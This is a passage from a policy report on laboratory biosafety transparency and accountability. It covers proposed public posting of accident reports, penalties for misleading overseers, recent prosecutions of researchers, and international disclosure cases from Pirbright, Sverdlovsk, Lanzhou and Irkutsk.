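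The larger change is that institutions would post every report, including those that never go to NIH, on their public websites for at least five years. At present NIH holds the reports and people can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which helps only those who know to ask. NIH (2026) has also drafted a compulsory form on which institutions would give a timeline, the training and protective equipment of those involved, any departure from approved procedures, the root cause, and the steps taken or planned in response, with dates. Institutions should use lay language as far as possible. They would name the lead scientist but give only job titles for everyone else, and leave out building names and room numbers. If an incident had been reported to NIH, the agency's final response would appear beside the report.

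People who live near a laboratory could learn from a page like that whether the same fault had happened before and whether the institution kept its promises. NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) records that the campaign group Biosafety Now had urged the agency to make transparency and public involvement "a cornerstone". The pages could also help other laboratories, since one university's account of a failed hose could prompt another to check its own. That is harder when the account is held in a federal file.

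The case against publishing accident reports is that people will report less if they know that strangers will read them. An institution that posts 20 honest reports will look worse than a rival that posts two. Lawyers may rewrite the root cause until it is useless. In a small laboratory, the words "graduate student" may identify one person. One respondent to ABSA International's surveys wanted NIH, when awarding grants, to consider how an institution had responded to safety lapses, and nine others endorsed the comment. If NIH did so, an institution could lose funding over accidents it had made public.

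The hospital evidence supports only part of this objection. Nurses wanted protection for the person who reports, and an institution can provide that while still publishing what happened. The draft mostly follows this approach, but it would require publishing the lead scientist's name. The lead scientist often decides whether an event counts as an accident, and can avoid the publicity by deciding that it doesn't. NIH could require the grant number and the microbe instead of the name. A determined reader could still look up the scientist, but an ordinary web search would no longer show the name beside the word "accident".

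For less serious events, the draft does offer confidentiality. A National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center would collect voluntary reports of near misses and procedural failures and study them with the identities removed. NIH would not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions if nothing had escaped and nobody had caught an infection. Scientists have wanted a system like this for years, modeled on aviation's confidential reports. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* argues that serious accidents often follow a series of common mistakes, which near misses reveal while there is still time to correct them. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* found that no anonymous, voluntary and non-punitive system existed for select agents.

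The two reporting routes could conflict at BSL-3 and BSL-4. If a hose comes loose and is reattached within two seconds, the laboratory has to decide whether that was an incident, which must be reported to NIH within a day and is then posted on the website, or a near miss, which it may report in confidence or not at all. NIH would need to publish worked examples, or the argument over Wisconsin would recur with more at stake. It would also need a way to find incidents that institutions never reported, such as a check like Canada's, because otherwise the public couldn't tell whether a laboratory with no listed incidents was safe or had failed to report them.

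## Penalising those who mislead overseers

A laboratory that hides an accident avoids bad publicity, at least for a while, so penalties have to make honesty the safer choice. American law has many penalties, from a supervised repair plan to prison. But overseers can punish a scientist or a university much more easily than they can punish a government agency, and a case that depends on paperwork can take more than five years.

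### The penalties in rising order

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What they must show | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Federal Select Agent Program, with the laboratory's agreement | Serious or repeated violations, but no immediate danger | Deadlines and close monitoring |
| Suspension or loss of registration | Federal Select Agent Program | A breach of the regulations, or a need to protect health or safety | An end to some or all work with select agents |
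| Civil fine under select-agent law | The health department's inspector general, or the agriculture department | A breach, on the balance of probabilities | Originally $250,000 per violation for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, since raised for inflation |
| Loss of funding under the July 2026 policy | The funding agency | A failure to meet the policy's terms | Up to five years without federal life-sciences money |
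| Suspension and debarment | An official in the department concerned | For suspension, adequate evidence and an urgent need; for debarment, serious misconduct on the balance of probabilities | Exclusion from federal grants and contracts, generally for up to three years |
| False-claims liability | A civil court, after the Justice Department or a whistleblower sues | A false statement that mattered to payment, made knowingly or recklessly | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |
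| Prosecution for false statements | A criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt, a deliberate lie about something that mattered | Usually five years in prison |
| Prosecution for conspiracy | A criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt, an agreement to break the law or defraud the government, and usually a step towards doing so | Usually five years in prison |

Overseers can go as far as withdrawing a grant without showing that anyone lied. A laboratory can therefore lose its registration over an honest mistake. Deliberate deception may bring the same penalty, because a regulator can prove that a rule was broken more easily than that someone meant to deceive. Debarment can last longer than the usual three years, and the health department excluded EcoHealth Alliance for five.

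It is harder to punish someone for staying silent than for lying. The law on false statements also covers concealing a fact, but courts generally ask whether the person had a legal duty to disclose it. If a university says nothing about a needlestick with ordinary tuberculosis, it may have broken no federal reporting rule, in which case prosecutors would have little to charge. But if a federal investigator asks about the accident and the biosafety officer knowingly denies it happened, the denial could be a crime.

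The penalties most likely to worry a university's lawyers are those under the False Claims Act. The Act covers people who obtain federal money by making a false statement, including those who recklessly ignored whether it was true. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15 and 30 per cent of what it recovers. In March 2019 the Justice Department announced that Duke University would pay $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified research data to win and keep federal grants. The former employee who brought the suit received more than $33 million. The research did not involve dangerous pathogens, but the Act also applies to virology grants.

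### What the July 2026 policy adds

Under the July 2026 policy, an agency may immediately revoke a violator's current funding and bar them from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The penalties specifically cover researchers who sign a negative attestation they know is false. The bar is narrower than debarment because it applies only to life-sciences funding, but its effect on a virologist would be nearly the same.

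A scientist who never lied but failed to "recognize and report" an unexpected dangerous result may lose funding for as long as one who signed a false attestation. Excusing every failure to notice would reward people for not looking, but the penalty could also discourage late reports. A scientist who realises in June that a result from March was dangerous gain-of-function research may decide to say nothing, because the policy promises no leniency for a late but voluntary report. The False Claims Act handles this better, because a court can reduce triple damages to double if the person comes forward within 30 days of learning the facts and cooperates fully.

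Two new grant terms extend the threat of penalties to institutions. One lets an agency treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. The other requires the recipient to confirm that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. A false-claims case fails unless the false statement was material, meaning that it could naturally influence that decision, so the new term should make it easier to sue over a false attestation.

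The term will not win the case by itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it so, and that judges should also look at how the government behaves. If an agency learns of a violation and keeps paying, the defendant can argue that the violation never mattered. An NIH official who knowingly lets one false attestation pass could therefore weaken the government's case against a later one.

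The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research is vague enough to leave room for dispute over cases like the Boston University chimera. This causes another difficulty, because a court should not treat an honest answer as fraud. However, the Supreme Court decided in 2023 that liability depends on what defendants believed at the time, even if a lawyer can later find a reasonable reading of the rule that excuses them. A researcher who sincerely thought the answer was "no" would therefore have a defence, but one who signed "no" after writing to a colleague that the experiment was obviously covered would have a much weaker one.

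Many grants will not contain these terms until the agencies' deadline in January 2027.

### What a false attestation costs on average

Suppose the outside review body audits negative attestations at the maximum rate of 25 per cent, and an audit has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a false answer. The chance of catching a particular lie is then 12.5 per cent (0.25 × 0.5). If a researcher who receives $2 million a year loses five years of it when caught, the penalty is $10 million and the expected loss from lying is $1.25 million.

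If the body audits less, the expected loss falls in proportion. The last column of the table assumes that the researcher lies on four proposals and that the audits are independent.

| Share of attestations audited | Chance of catching one lie | Expected loss from one lie | Chance of catching at least one lie in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | $1.25 million | 41% |
| 20% | 10% | $1 million | 34% |
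| 10% | 5% | $500,000 | 19% |
| 5% | 2.5% | $250,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.5% | $50,000 | 2% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An expected loss of $1.25 million deters lying only if honesty would cost the researcher less. Suppose an honest answer sends a $2 million project to the review body, which has an even chance of blocking it. Honesty then costs the researcher $1 million on average. On these figures, lying costs more than honesty at an audit rate of 25 per cent and the same at 20 per cent. Below 20 per cent it costs less, and the policy allows the body to do no audits.

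The other assumptions matter as much. The ban can be shorter than five years, and a two-year ban would reduce the expected loss at the maximum audit rate to $500,000. The loss would also fall to $500,000 if the ban lasted five years but auditors spotted one false answer in five instead of one in two.

The calculation also leaves out some deterrents to lying. A colleague may report the researcher, an agency's staff may spot the problem before paying, or readers may notice it in the published paper. The researcher could also face false-claims liability or prosecution, and most scientists have reasons to tell the truth that have nothing to do with audits. The calculation is still a reason for the government to focus on catching lies. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the punishment. A guaranteed audit rate of 10 per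 cent, with auditors who can ask for laboratory records, would probably deter more lying than a longer ban that hardly anyone expects to face.

The penalty is too severe to be believable when applied to a whole university. A university that receives $400 million a year for life sciences would lose $2 billion over five years, and hundreds of laboratories that did nothing wrong would close. No agency is likely to do this over one researcher's false attestation, and universities know it. A smaller penalty, such as a fine or a year of outside checks on every proposal, would be more believable.

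### Thomas Butler and the missing plague vials

The best-known American prosecution of a pathogen researcher began in January 2003, when Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, told a safety officer that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. The anthrax letters had been mailed little more than a year earlier, and dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock, but the vials were never found. After questioning, Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed them. He later withdrew it, saying that the agents had misled him into signing.

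Prosecutors first charged Butler with lying to the FBI, smuggling plague samples into the country from Tanzania and related offences. They then added dozens of counts of fraud and theft, alleging that he had diverted drug companies' payments for clinical trials from the university. When he went to trial in November 2003, he faced 69 counts.

The jury convicted him of 47 charges on 1 December. Forty-four concerned the money. The other three concerned plague bacteria that he had sent back to Tanzania by courier without the required export licence, in a parcel described as "laboratory materials". The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials and of smuggling plague into the United States. In March 2004 the judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

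The case is therefore a poor example of punishing someone for misleading overseers, because the jury rejected the charge that came closest to that. The parcel was a real breach, since a courier needs to know that a package contains plague, and the fraud convictions survived an appeal. But a scientist elsewhere who found a gap in an inventory could have concluded from Lubbock that reporting it might lead investigators to search every contract he or she had ever signed. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the attorney general before the trial about the effect on other researchers. The size of that effect is hard to judge because nobody can count the losses that scientists later chose not to report.

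### David Morens and the private email account

David Morens was a senior adviser in the director's office at NIAID, NIH's infectious-disease institute, from 2006 to 2022, and did not run a laboratory. His offence was keeping official discussions where Freedom of Information Act requests would not reach them.

After NIH terminated EcoHealth's bat coronavirus grant in April 2020, Morens agreed to help the grant's lead scientist win it back and to counter the idea that covid had leaked from a laboratory. Expecting that someone would request their correspondence, the two men and a third person agreed in writing to use Morens's personal Gmail account, according to the Justice Department's account of his plea, reprinted in Healthcare Journal's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty to Charges*. There they exchanged internal NIH information, edited EcoHealth's letters to NIH's leadership and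 passed messages to a senior NIAID official. All of these were federal records that belonged on government systems.

Morens also admitted conspiring over illegal gifts. The scientist sent wine to Morens's home to thank him for "behind-the-scenes shenanigans". According to prosecutors, Morens then proposed to earn the wine by writing a commentary in a leading medical journal that argued for a natural origin of covid.

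A grand jury indicted David Morens on 16 April 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), and prosecutors announced the charges on 28 April. *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland) lists maximum prison terms of five years for conspiracy, 20 years for each count of destroying or falsifying records in a federal investigation, and three years for each count of concealing records. On 18 August he pleaded guilty to conspiracy alone, so he faced up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 (Carlson and Stein, 2026, *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records*).

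The court set his sentencing for 12 November, according to ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). Searches in early December found no report of a sentence. The judge may have postponed the hearing.

The plea matters to anyone who relies on records requests, because an agency searches only its own systems and the requester cannot tell if an official has moved the conversation elsewhere. Even an honest answer from NIH's records office would have been incomplete. House Republicans investigating the pandemic's origins examined Morens's emails and accused him of concealing records. He denied to Congress that he had used the account to evade the law, and has apologised at hearings for how he handled records.

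Morens's conviction does not show that covid came from a laboratory. Carlson and Stein note that many researchers think the available evidence favours a natural origin. Morens could have argued for that view from his official email account without committing a crime.

### Vincent Munster, Claude Kwe and the 113 vials

On 25 January 2026 two virologists from NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories landed in Detroit on their way back from Brazzaville, in the Republic of Congo, which had an mpox outbreak. Vincent Munster, a Dutch citizen, heads the laboratory's virus ecology section, and Claude Kwe, a Cameroonian citizen, is a research fellow there. Customs officers asked about a large black case. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan alleges in *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health* that both men falsely said it held diagnostics and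 testing equipment. The case contained 113 vials in foam coolers.

By the time prosecutors filed a criminal complaint on 2 June, the FBI had tested 20 of the vials. Seventeen contained inactivated mpox virus, one contained chickenpox virus, and two contained only human DNA. Prosecutors accuse the men of conspiring to smuggle mpox into the country and of making false statements. They face up to five years in prison. No court has found that either man did anything wrong.

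Other scientists have publicly defended the accused. A dozen told Houghton and Allen (2026), in *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*, that any offence seemed to concern paperwork and had put nobody in danger. Phelan (2026), in *Feds Charge 2 NIH Scientists With ‘Conspiracy to Smuggle’ Deadly Virus*, asked whether bringing back inactivated virus was a crime. Import rules are generally less strict for material that can no longer infect anyone, though the importer may still have to certify that it is harmless.

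That certificate matters because a customs officer cannot see whether a virus is dead, and even the Army laboratory at Dugway sent out live anthrax for 12 years, believing it was dead. The FBI's results support the scientists on the 17 mpox vials, but 93 vials were still untested when prosecutors filed the complaint. Even if every vial was harmless, the officers in January had only the travellers' word for it.

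The false-statement charge does not depend on whether the vials were dangerous. Prosecutors would have to prove that each man said something untrue, knew it was untrue, and said it about a matter that could affect the officers' decision. The exact words will be important, because a virologist might loosely describe inactivated samples as diagnostic material if he meant to use them to develop or check a test, and a jury might find that careless but not dishonest. An answer that mentioned only equipment would be harder to explain.

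A limited search in early December found no report of an indictment, plea or dismissal, and no response to the charges from either man. The case may have progressed without much publicity.

### Whom the penalties reach, and how soon

All three prosecutions were of individuals. Institutions usually pay a settlement instead, as Texas A&M did when it paid $1 million over its unreported infections. This is partly sensible, since an institution can't be imprisoned. But it means the people who decided not to report may lose nothing, while the money comes from a budget that also funds other people's work.

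Public universities also have some protection from the False Claims Act. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers cannot use it to sue a state, and courts have treated many state universities as part of their states. The new grant term on materiality will therefore probably be most useful against private universities and companies. Texas A&M and Wisconsin, where federal overseers learned of accidents late, are both public.

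Federal agencies are the hardest to penalise, and as of 2017 none of their laboratories had paid a select-agent fine. The July 2026 policy sets no penalty for an agency that overlooks a false attestation or misses its own deadlines. In 2024 a House committee's staff concluded that the health department had misled Congress about a planned mpox experiment, but the finding carried no penalty. The committee could hold hearings, issue subpoenas or try to cut a budget, but each needs political support. In Morens's case the government punished a retired adviser but did not charge the agency whose records were incomplete.

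Cases move faster when someone finds a physical object, or finds one missing, than when they depend on records. Butler's trial ended less than 11 months after he reported the vials missing, and prosecutors charged Munster and Kwe about four months after their flight. But Morens pleaded guilty more than six years after NIH terminated the grant he was trying to restore, and the health department debarred EcoHealth more than five years after its missing report was due.

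Delay can make some punishments impossible. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime, so people who conceal one for long enough may escape prosecution. In a conspiracy, the five years run from the last act that advanced it. An agency also can't dismiss an official who has already retired, as Morens had. A funder can act much sooner. NIH could have withheld EcoHealth's next payment when the report was a month late, and would have needed to prove only that the report hadn't arrived.

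### The dispute over the 2026 cases

Officials present the 2026 cases as overdue accountability. When prosecutors announced the Morens indictment, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the allegations "a profound abuse of trust" during a pandemic. In Detroit, the FBI's Jennifer Runyan said no researcher's credentials put them above the law. Some outsiders also support the case against Morens. Gary Ruskin, whose group U.S. Right to Know depends on records requests, welcomed the indictment as a stand for transparency. Robert Fisher, a Boston lawyer with no part in the case, told Carlson and Stein the charges looked solid and that government officials should meet a higher standard.

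Many scientists see the arrests as part of a political campaign. Houghton and Allen group them with other actions from the same months, including a senator's demand that Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID during the pandemic, appear before a committee, and a ban on federal funding for a virologist in North Carolina. In each case, they write, senior officials or members of Congress relied on unproven theories that reckless virologists had harmed the public. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the criminal prosecution of scientists "a classic authoritarian tactic", though she would not comment on Morens or Fauci specifically.

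The two cases should be treated differently. Morens admitted agreeing in writing to evade a disclosure law, and a government of any party should prosecute that. Critics can fairly object to the FBI director's claim that Morens received "kickbacks", which is too strong a word for wine and a suggestion of expensive meals. But even if a prosecutor had a political motive, that would not make hiding the emails lawful.

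The critics have a stronger argument in the Detroit case. The charges are unproved, and the samples that the FBI tested contained no live mpox. Yet the U.S. attorney, Jerome Gorgon, described the men as "smuggling viral pathogens on a packed commercial airplane", which would make most readers think the passengers were in danger. The announcement's headline also called them "foreign nationals", although their citizenship has no bearing on whether they lied. If customs officers usually confiscate undeclared, inactivated samples and fine the scientists carrying them, prosecutors should explain what made this case different, though the alleged lie might be a good enough explanation.

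Kim Hasenkrug, who worked at Rocky Mountain Laboratories for 31 years, thinks the affair "just gives ammunition" to opponents of valuable research. Some colleagues there were also annoyed that the alleged lapses had caused needless trouble. So not all scientists who doubt that the vials were dangerous consider the two men blameless.

The larger worry is that colleagues will become less open. A virologist who has watched these cases may write fewer emails, keep problems out of committee minutes, or ask a lawyer before telling a safety officer about a missing vial. There is no good measure of this yet, and someone who has become more guarded is unlikely to say so in a survey. But the worry is reasonable, because accident reporting already depends on people who expect to suffer for coming forward.

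Prosecutors could reduce that fear without giving up cases like Morens's. They could state publicly that they will not use a prompt, truthful report of an accident or a missing sample as the starting point for unrelated charges, and that they will reserve prosecution for people who lie, or who hide or destroy records. Butler's colleagues had no such assurance in 2003, and a scientist who found a sample missing today would not have one either.

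## Oversight and disclosure outside the United States

American penalties lose most of their force abroad. The US health department could stop funding the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but it could not make the institute hand over a laboratory notebook. According to GAO, 19 countries and Taiwan now have BSL-4 laboratories, and four more countries are planning or building them. What the public learns about an accident at one of these laboratories depends mostly on the local government, and governments have differed widely in how much they disclose.

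### GAO's comparison of ten G20 members

In February 2026 GAO compared American biosafety guidance with that of ten members of the G20, the group of large economies. It took ten components of good practice from the federal biosafety manual: risk assessment, a biosafety programme, a biosecurity programme, occupational health, emergency response, institutional policies, review of research, staff training, inventories, and transport of materials. Eight experts checked the list. GAO then searched each member's public laws, regulations and guidelines for similar language and rated each component as comparable, somewhat comparable or not comparable.

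| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |

GAO also looked for the extra precautions that American rules require for select agents and dual-use research. These precautions fall under nine of the ten components. Canada's documents had comparable language for seven of the nine, and Australia's and China's for six each. For example, China's documents required a plan to secure dangerous agents, but GAO found no requirement to vet the people who handle them. Some governments may keep such rules secret, so the true counts could be higher.

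GAO compared documents and did not examine whether anybody enforces them, so the table is not a safety ranking. It also measured every country against an advisory manual, so a country gets the same credit for a recommendation as for a law backed by inspectors. Japan scored zero because the general rules GAO found there cover only genetically modified organisms. Japanese officials said that research institutes usually take those rules into account for other microbes too, and at least two universities publish biosafety manuals. GAO did not include Russia in the comparison.

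The comparison is most useful for finding gaps in what governments have written down. Biosecurity was a common gap, and three members had nothing comparable on it. Someone judging a particular laboratory can conclude from a high score only that there is a published standard to hold it to.

### Britain's inspector and its register

The table leaves out much of how oversight works in the United Kingdom. The main overseer of pathogen laboratories there is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, which has legal powers to enter premises, demand documents, order improvements, stop work and prosecute. HSE does not fund the research it inspects, so it has a degree of independence that CDC and APHIS lack.

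British rules apply to laboratory work regardless of who funds it. An employer must normally notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) at least 20 working days before first using microbes that cause human disease. Separate regulations from 2014 cover genetically modified organisms and sort the work into four classes of risk. Laboratories must notify HSE of their premises and of each project above the lowest class, and for the two highest classes they must wait for its consent. An American start-up with an unlisted pathogen and no federal money escapes most US biosafety rules, but in Britain it would have to contact HSE before it began work.

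HSE puts notifications about modified organisms on a public register, where neighbours can look up who is doing what kind of work and where. It can leave out details for security or commercial confidentiality. It also publishes its enforcement notices and names the recipients, whereas the American select agent programme publishes totals. British employers must report any accident that released, or could have released, an agent likely to cause severe human illness, so they must report some near misses that American laboratories may leave unreported.

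The register omits work with natural, unmodified pathogens, which is a large gap. Security rules are also less visible. A 2001 law requires holders of dangerous pathogens on a fixed list to notify the Home Office and lets the police require better security. In its main comparison, GAO counted only documents that cover microbes generally, which probably explains why Britain got no credit for biosecurity or inventories. The same test would have excluded the regulations behind the public register.

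### Pirbright, 2007

Britain had less independent oversight of animal disease laboratories until an accident exposed the arrangement. On 3 August 2007 the government confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a farm in Surrey. Within days scientists had identified the virus as a strain collected in 1967. It no longer circulated in animals, but two organisations worked with it at Pirbright, a few miles away: the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, and Merial, a company that made vaccines in large volumes.

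HSE led an investigation, and Brian Spratt of Imperial College London chaired a separate scientific review. The government published both on 7 September, five weeks after the first case. The investigators considered the air, the staff and the drains as possible escape routes, and concluded that the drains were the most likely. Waste water that could still contain live virus ran to a final treatment plant through old pipes, which were cracked and had tree roots growing into them. Heavy rain that July probably brought contaminated water to the surface, and construction vehicles then drove through the mud and out past the first farm.

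The inquiries could not prove which organisation had released the virus, but they established enough to fix the problem and published facts that embarrassed everyone involved. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had not settled who should pay. The agriculture department licensed and inspected the laboratories and was also a major customer of the institute. A further review, led by Bill Callaghan, a former chair of HSE's governing commission, recommended moving the inspections to HSE, and the government did so.

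Inspectors had visited Pirbright without getting the drains repaired, so the case does not show that British laboratories are unusually safe. The investigators were also lucky that the strain was distinctive and that the disease hardly ever infects people, which meant the government was not admitting that it had endangered public health. But HSE's staff could rely on being able to dig up the pipes, read the production records and interview the workers, and ministers could not easily stop the publication of findings that reflected badly on their department.

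### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Soviet citizens had no such investigators. In April 1979, people in southern Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) began dying of anthrax. The city had a military biological facility, but officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital's records. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980. The Soviet government kept blaming the meat, and in 1988 it sent doctors abroad to present that explanation. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found them convincing.

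The meat explanation was plausible, because people do catch anthrax from infected animals. But two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, which the state failed to collect. When outsiders got access to this evidence, it discredited the explanation by showing that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city.

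The team interviewed families and survivors to work out where each victim had been during the day in early April. It reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that Monday 2 April was the only day fitting the outbreak when the wind had blown in that direction. The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

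Mapping the victims showed, 15 years later, where the anthrax came from, but not what went wrong inside the facility. Former insiders have blamed a missing filter, but no published record from the facility confirms it. Other laboratories would need to know which procedure failed, and only the facility's own papers could show that.

### Lanzhou, 2019

One-party states sometimes disclose the cause of an outbreak. The brucellosis outbreak in Lanzhou, in north-western China, came to light in late 2019 when students and staff at a veterinary research institute tested positive. City and provincial officials traced it to a nearby factory that made *Brucella* vaccine for animals. The factory had used expired disinfectant between 24 July and 20 August, so its waste gas still contained live bacteria, which the wind carried over the institute. The authorities published this explanation that December.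 They withdrew the factory's licence to make the vaccine in January, and the company apologised.

The cause became public sooner than the number of infections. At the end of December, officials had acknowledged fewer than 200 infections at the institute. In September 2020 the city's health commission reported 3,245, and the total later passed 10,000. Some of the rise reflects wider testing, but nearby residents did not know for months that they might need antibiotics.

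The Lanzhou leak was also less damaging for the government to admit than the Sverdlovsk leak would have been. The source was a vaccine factory, its mistake was easy to describe, and brucellosis seldom spreads between people, so no other country had reason to close its borders. Outsiders still had to take the official investigation largely on trust. Its findings fit the known facts well, and officials blamed a subsidiary of a state-owned company, so there is no obvious reason to think they invented the findings.

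### Irkutsk, 2026

Daria Shipilova, who was 28, worked at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia. *Growth of the Anti-Plague System during the Soviet Period* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2006) describes how the network of such institutes expanded to over 100 facilities and did weapons-related work as well as protecting the public from natural outbreaks.

An anonymous colleague said that Shipilova developed what seemed like a cold at work and then got worse. Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026), a translation of an investigation by the local outlet People of Baikal, reports that she went into hospital in the nearby town of Shelekhov on 29 September and died on the night of 1–2 October. Officials quarantined the hospital and isolated about 200 of her contacts. The regional governor, Igor Kobzev, said the reason was "a particularly dangerous infection". Russia's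 chief public health officer, Anna Popova, flew in the same day. Workers who came to disinfect Shipilova's building told a resident that a young woman had died of a deadly virus, but on a later visit one of them told a neighbour they were spraying for cockroaches.

The first reports gave plague as the cause of death. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) cited a statement by a regional leader. Kanchwala (2026), in *Who Is Darya Shipilova?*, identifies him as the governor of neighbouring Buryatia. Gefen (2026), in *Mystery in Siberia*, reported that a test tube had allegedly broken and that the authorities had opened a criminal investigation into safety failures. Pro-government outlets soon deleted their stories about plague.

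Officials have since denied both plague and an accident. They attribute the death to pneumonia of unknown cause and say that tests found none of the microbes Shipilova worked with. In VSE42.RU's *Смерть лаборантки напугала Сибирь* (2026), Rospotrebnadzor, the Russian public health agency, says two commissions found no emergencies at the institute and full compliance with safety rules. In Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026), Kobzev describes the illness as community-acquired pneumonia. Doctors use that term for any pneumonia caught outside hospital, so it does not rule out infection at the laboratory.

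The official account could be true. Doctors often fail to find the microbe behind a severe pneumonia, even in well-equipped hospitals. A careful health service would isolate the contacts of a plague worker who died of a lung infection, without waiting for test results. Doctors usually watch people exposed to pneumonic plague for seven days, but the authorities ended all monitoring by 6 October, before seven days had passed. Stopping that early would have been reckless unless they had ruled out plague.

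There are also reasons for doubt. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, found that a D.N. Shipilova from the institute had co-authored research on plague bacteria earlier in the year. A second employee reportedly had pneumonia. Patnaik (2026), in *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia*, refers to two deaths, but other reports mention only one. The inspections are weak evidence because the institute belongs to Rospotrebnadzor, which also ran the public health response and announced the commissions' findings. In the United States, by contrast, CDC and APHIS inspect each other.

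Young (2026) reported in *Russia’s plague lab mystery* on 27 October that, more than three weeks after the death, Russian officials had still not disclosed what caused the pneumonia. Searches in early December found no later report that names a cause. Russia could answer most of the doubts by publishing the post-mortem results and sending samples to a foreign laboratory. A clean result from an independent laboratory would help the institute more than further denials. So far the evidence supports neither the conclusion that Shipilova died of plague nor the official assurance that her work was unrelated to her death.

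### What international bodies can demand

The Irkutsk case tested the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. A government must assess an unusual health event within 48 hours and, if it might become an international emergency, notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. For pneumonic plague and events of unknown cause, the government must notify the WHO if it judges that at least two of four criteria are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade.

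The duty applies whatever the source of the event, so it covers laboratory accidents. But each government decides whether its own event qualifies, much as an American researcher decides whether an experiment needs review, and if it decides the event does not, it has nothing to report.

WHO can also act on press reports. It may ask a government to verify a report, and the government should at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. WHO asked Russia about Shipilova on Saturday 3 October, according to ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died* (2026). Russia replied on Monday 5 October that the region had reported no recent plague and that about 200 contacts were in quarantine. WHO also wanted details of the tests and contact tracing, and on 7 October its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said it could not make a full risk assessment without them.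 Asked about a possible accident, his colleague Maria Van Kerkhove told reporters that she knew what they knew from the media.

The Kremlin's spokesman said the same day that Russia had informed WHO under established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Russia says it properly informed WHO of plague institute worker's death* (2026). That may be right if answering a request counts as informing. ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026) reported that the United States lodged a formal complaint and made its own request for information. Neither WHO nor the United States could force Russia to answer. WHO can share what it knows with other countries if a government refuses to cooperate, but it cannot fine a government or enter a laboratory uninvited.

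The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 offers even less. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, reminded them in December 2026 that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where Russia, China and the United States each have a veto.

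Members have agreed instead to exchange declarations by 15 April each year. These cover BSL-4 laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and factories that make human vaccines. In recent years a little over half of the members have filed one, and about a fifth of all members have made theirs public. Nobody checks the contents. The form on vaccine factories would not have covered the Lanzhou plant, which made its vaccine for animals. Russia could report the death in Irkutsk in its next declaration if the government considers it unusual.

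Declarations still have some value to readers who compare them from year to year. If a laboratory is listed one year and missing the next, readers can ask why. A government that files a false declaration also risks being caught in a lie, which it could avoid by declaring nothing.

The only two places known to hold live smallpox virus, CDC in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia, do admit international inspectors. WHO sends teams to both about every two years and publishes their reports. In September 2019, an explosion during maintenance work caused a fire at Vector. Matt Field (2019), in *An explosion rocked a Russian research facility*, reported that a local official said it posed no threat to the community. Foreigners could not check that on the day, but unlike at Irkutsk, they could read earlier inspection reports and expect another visit. The inspections exist because both governments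 accept them for smallpox, and no comparable system covers plague, anthrax or coronaviruses.

### What the missing Wuhan records prevent anyone from concluding

In 2021 WHO set up an advisory group of scientists from many countries to study how new pathogens emerge, starting with covid. In June 2025 the group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to natural spread from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information needed to investigate one.

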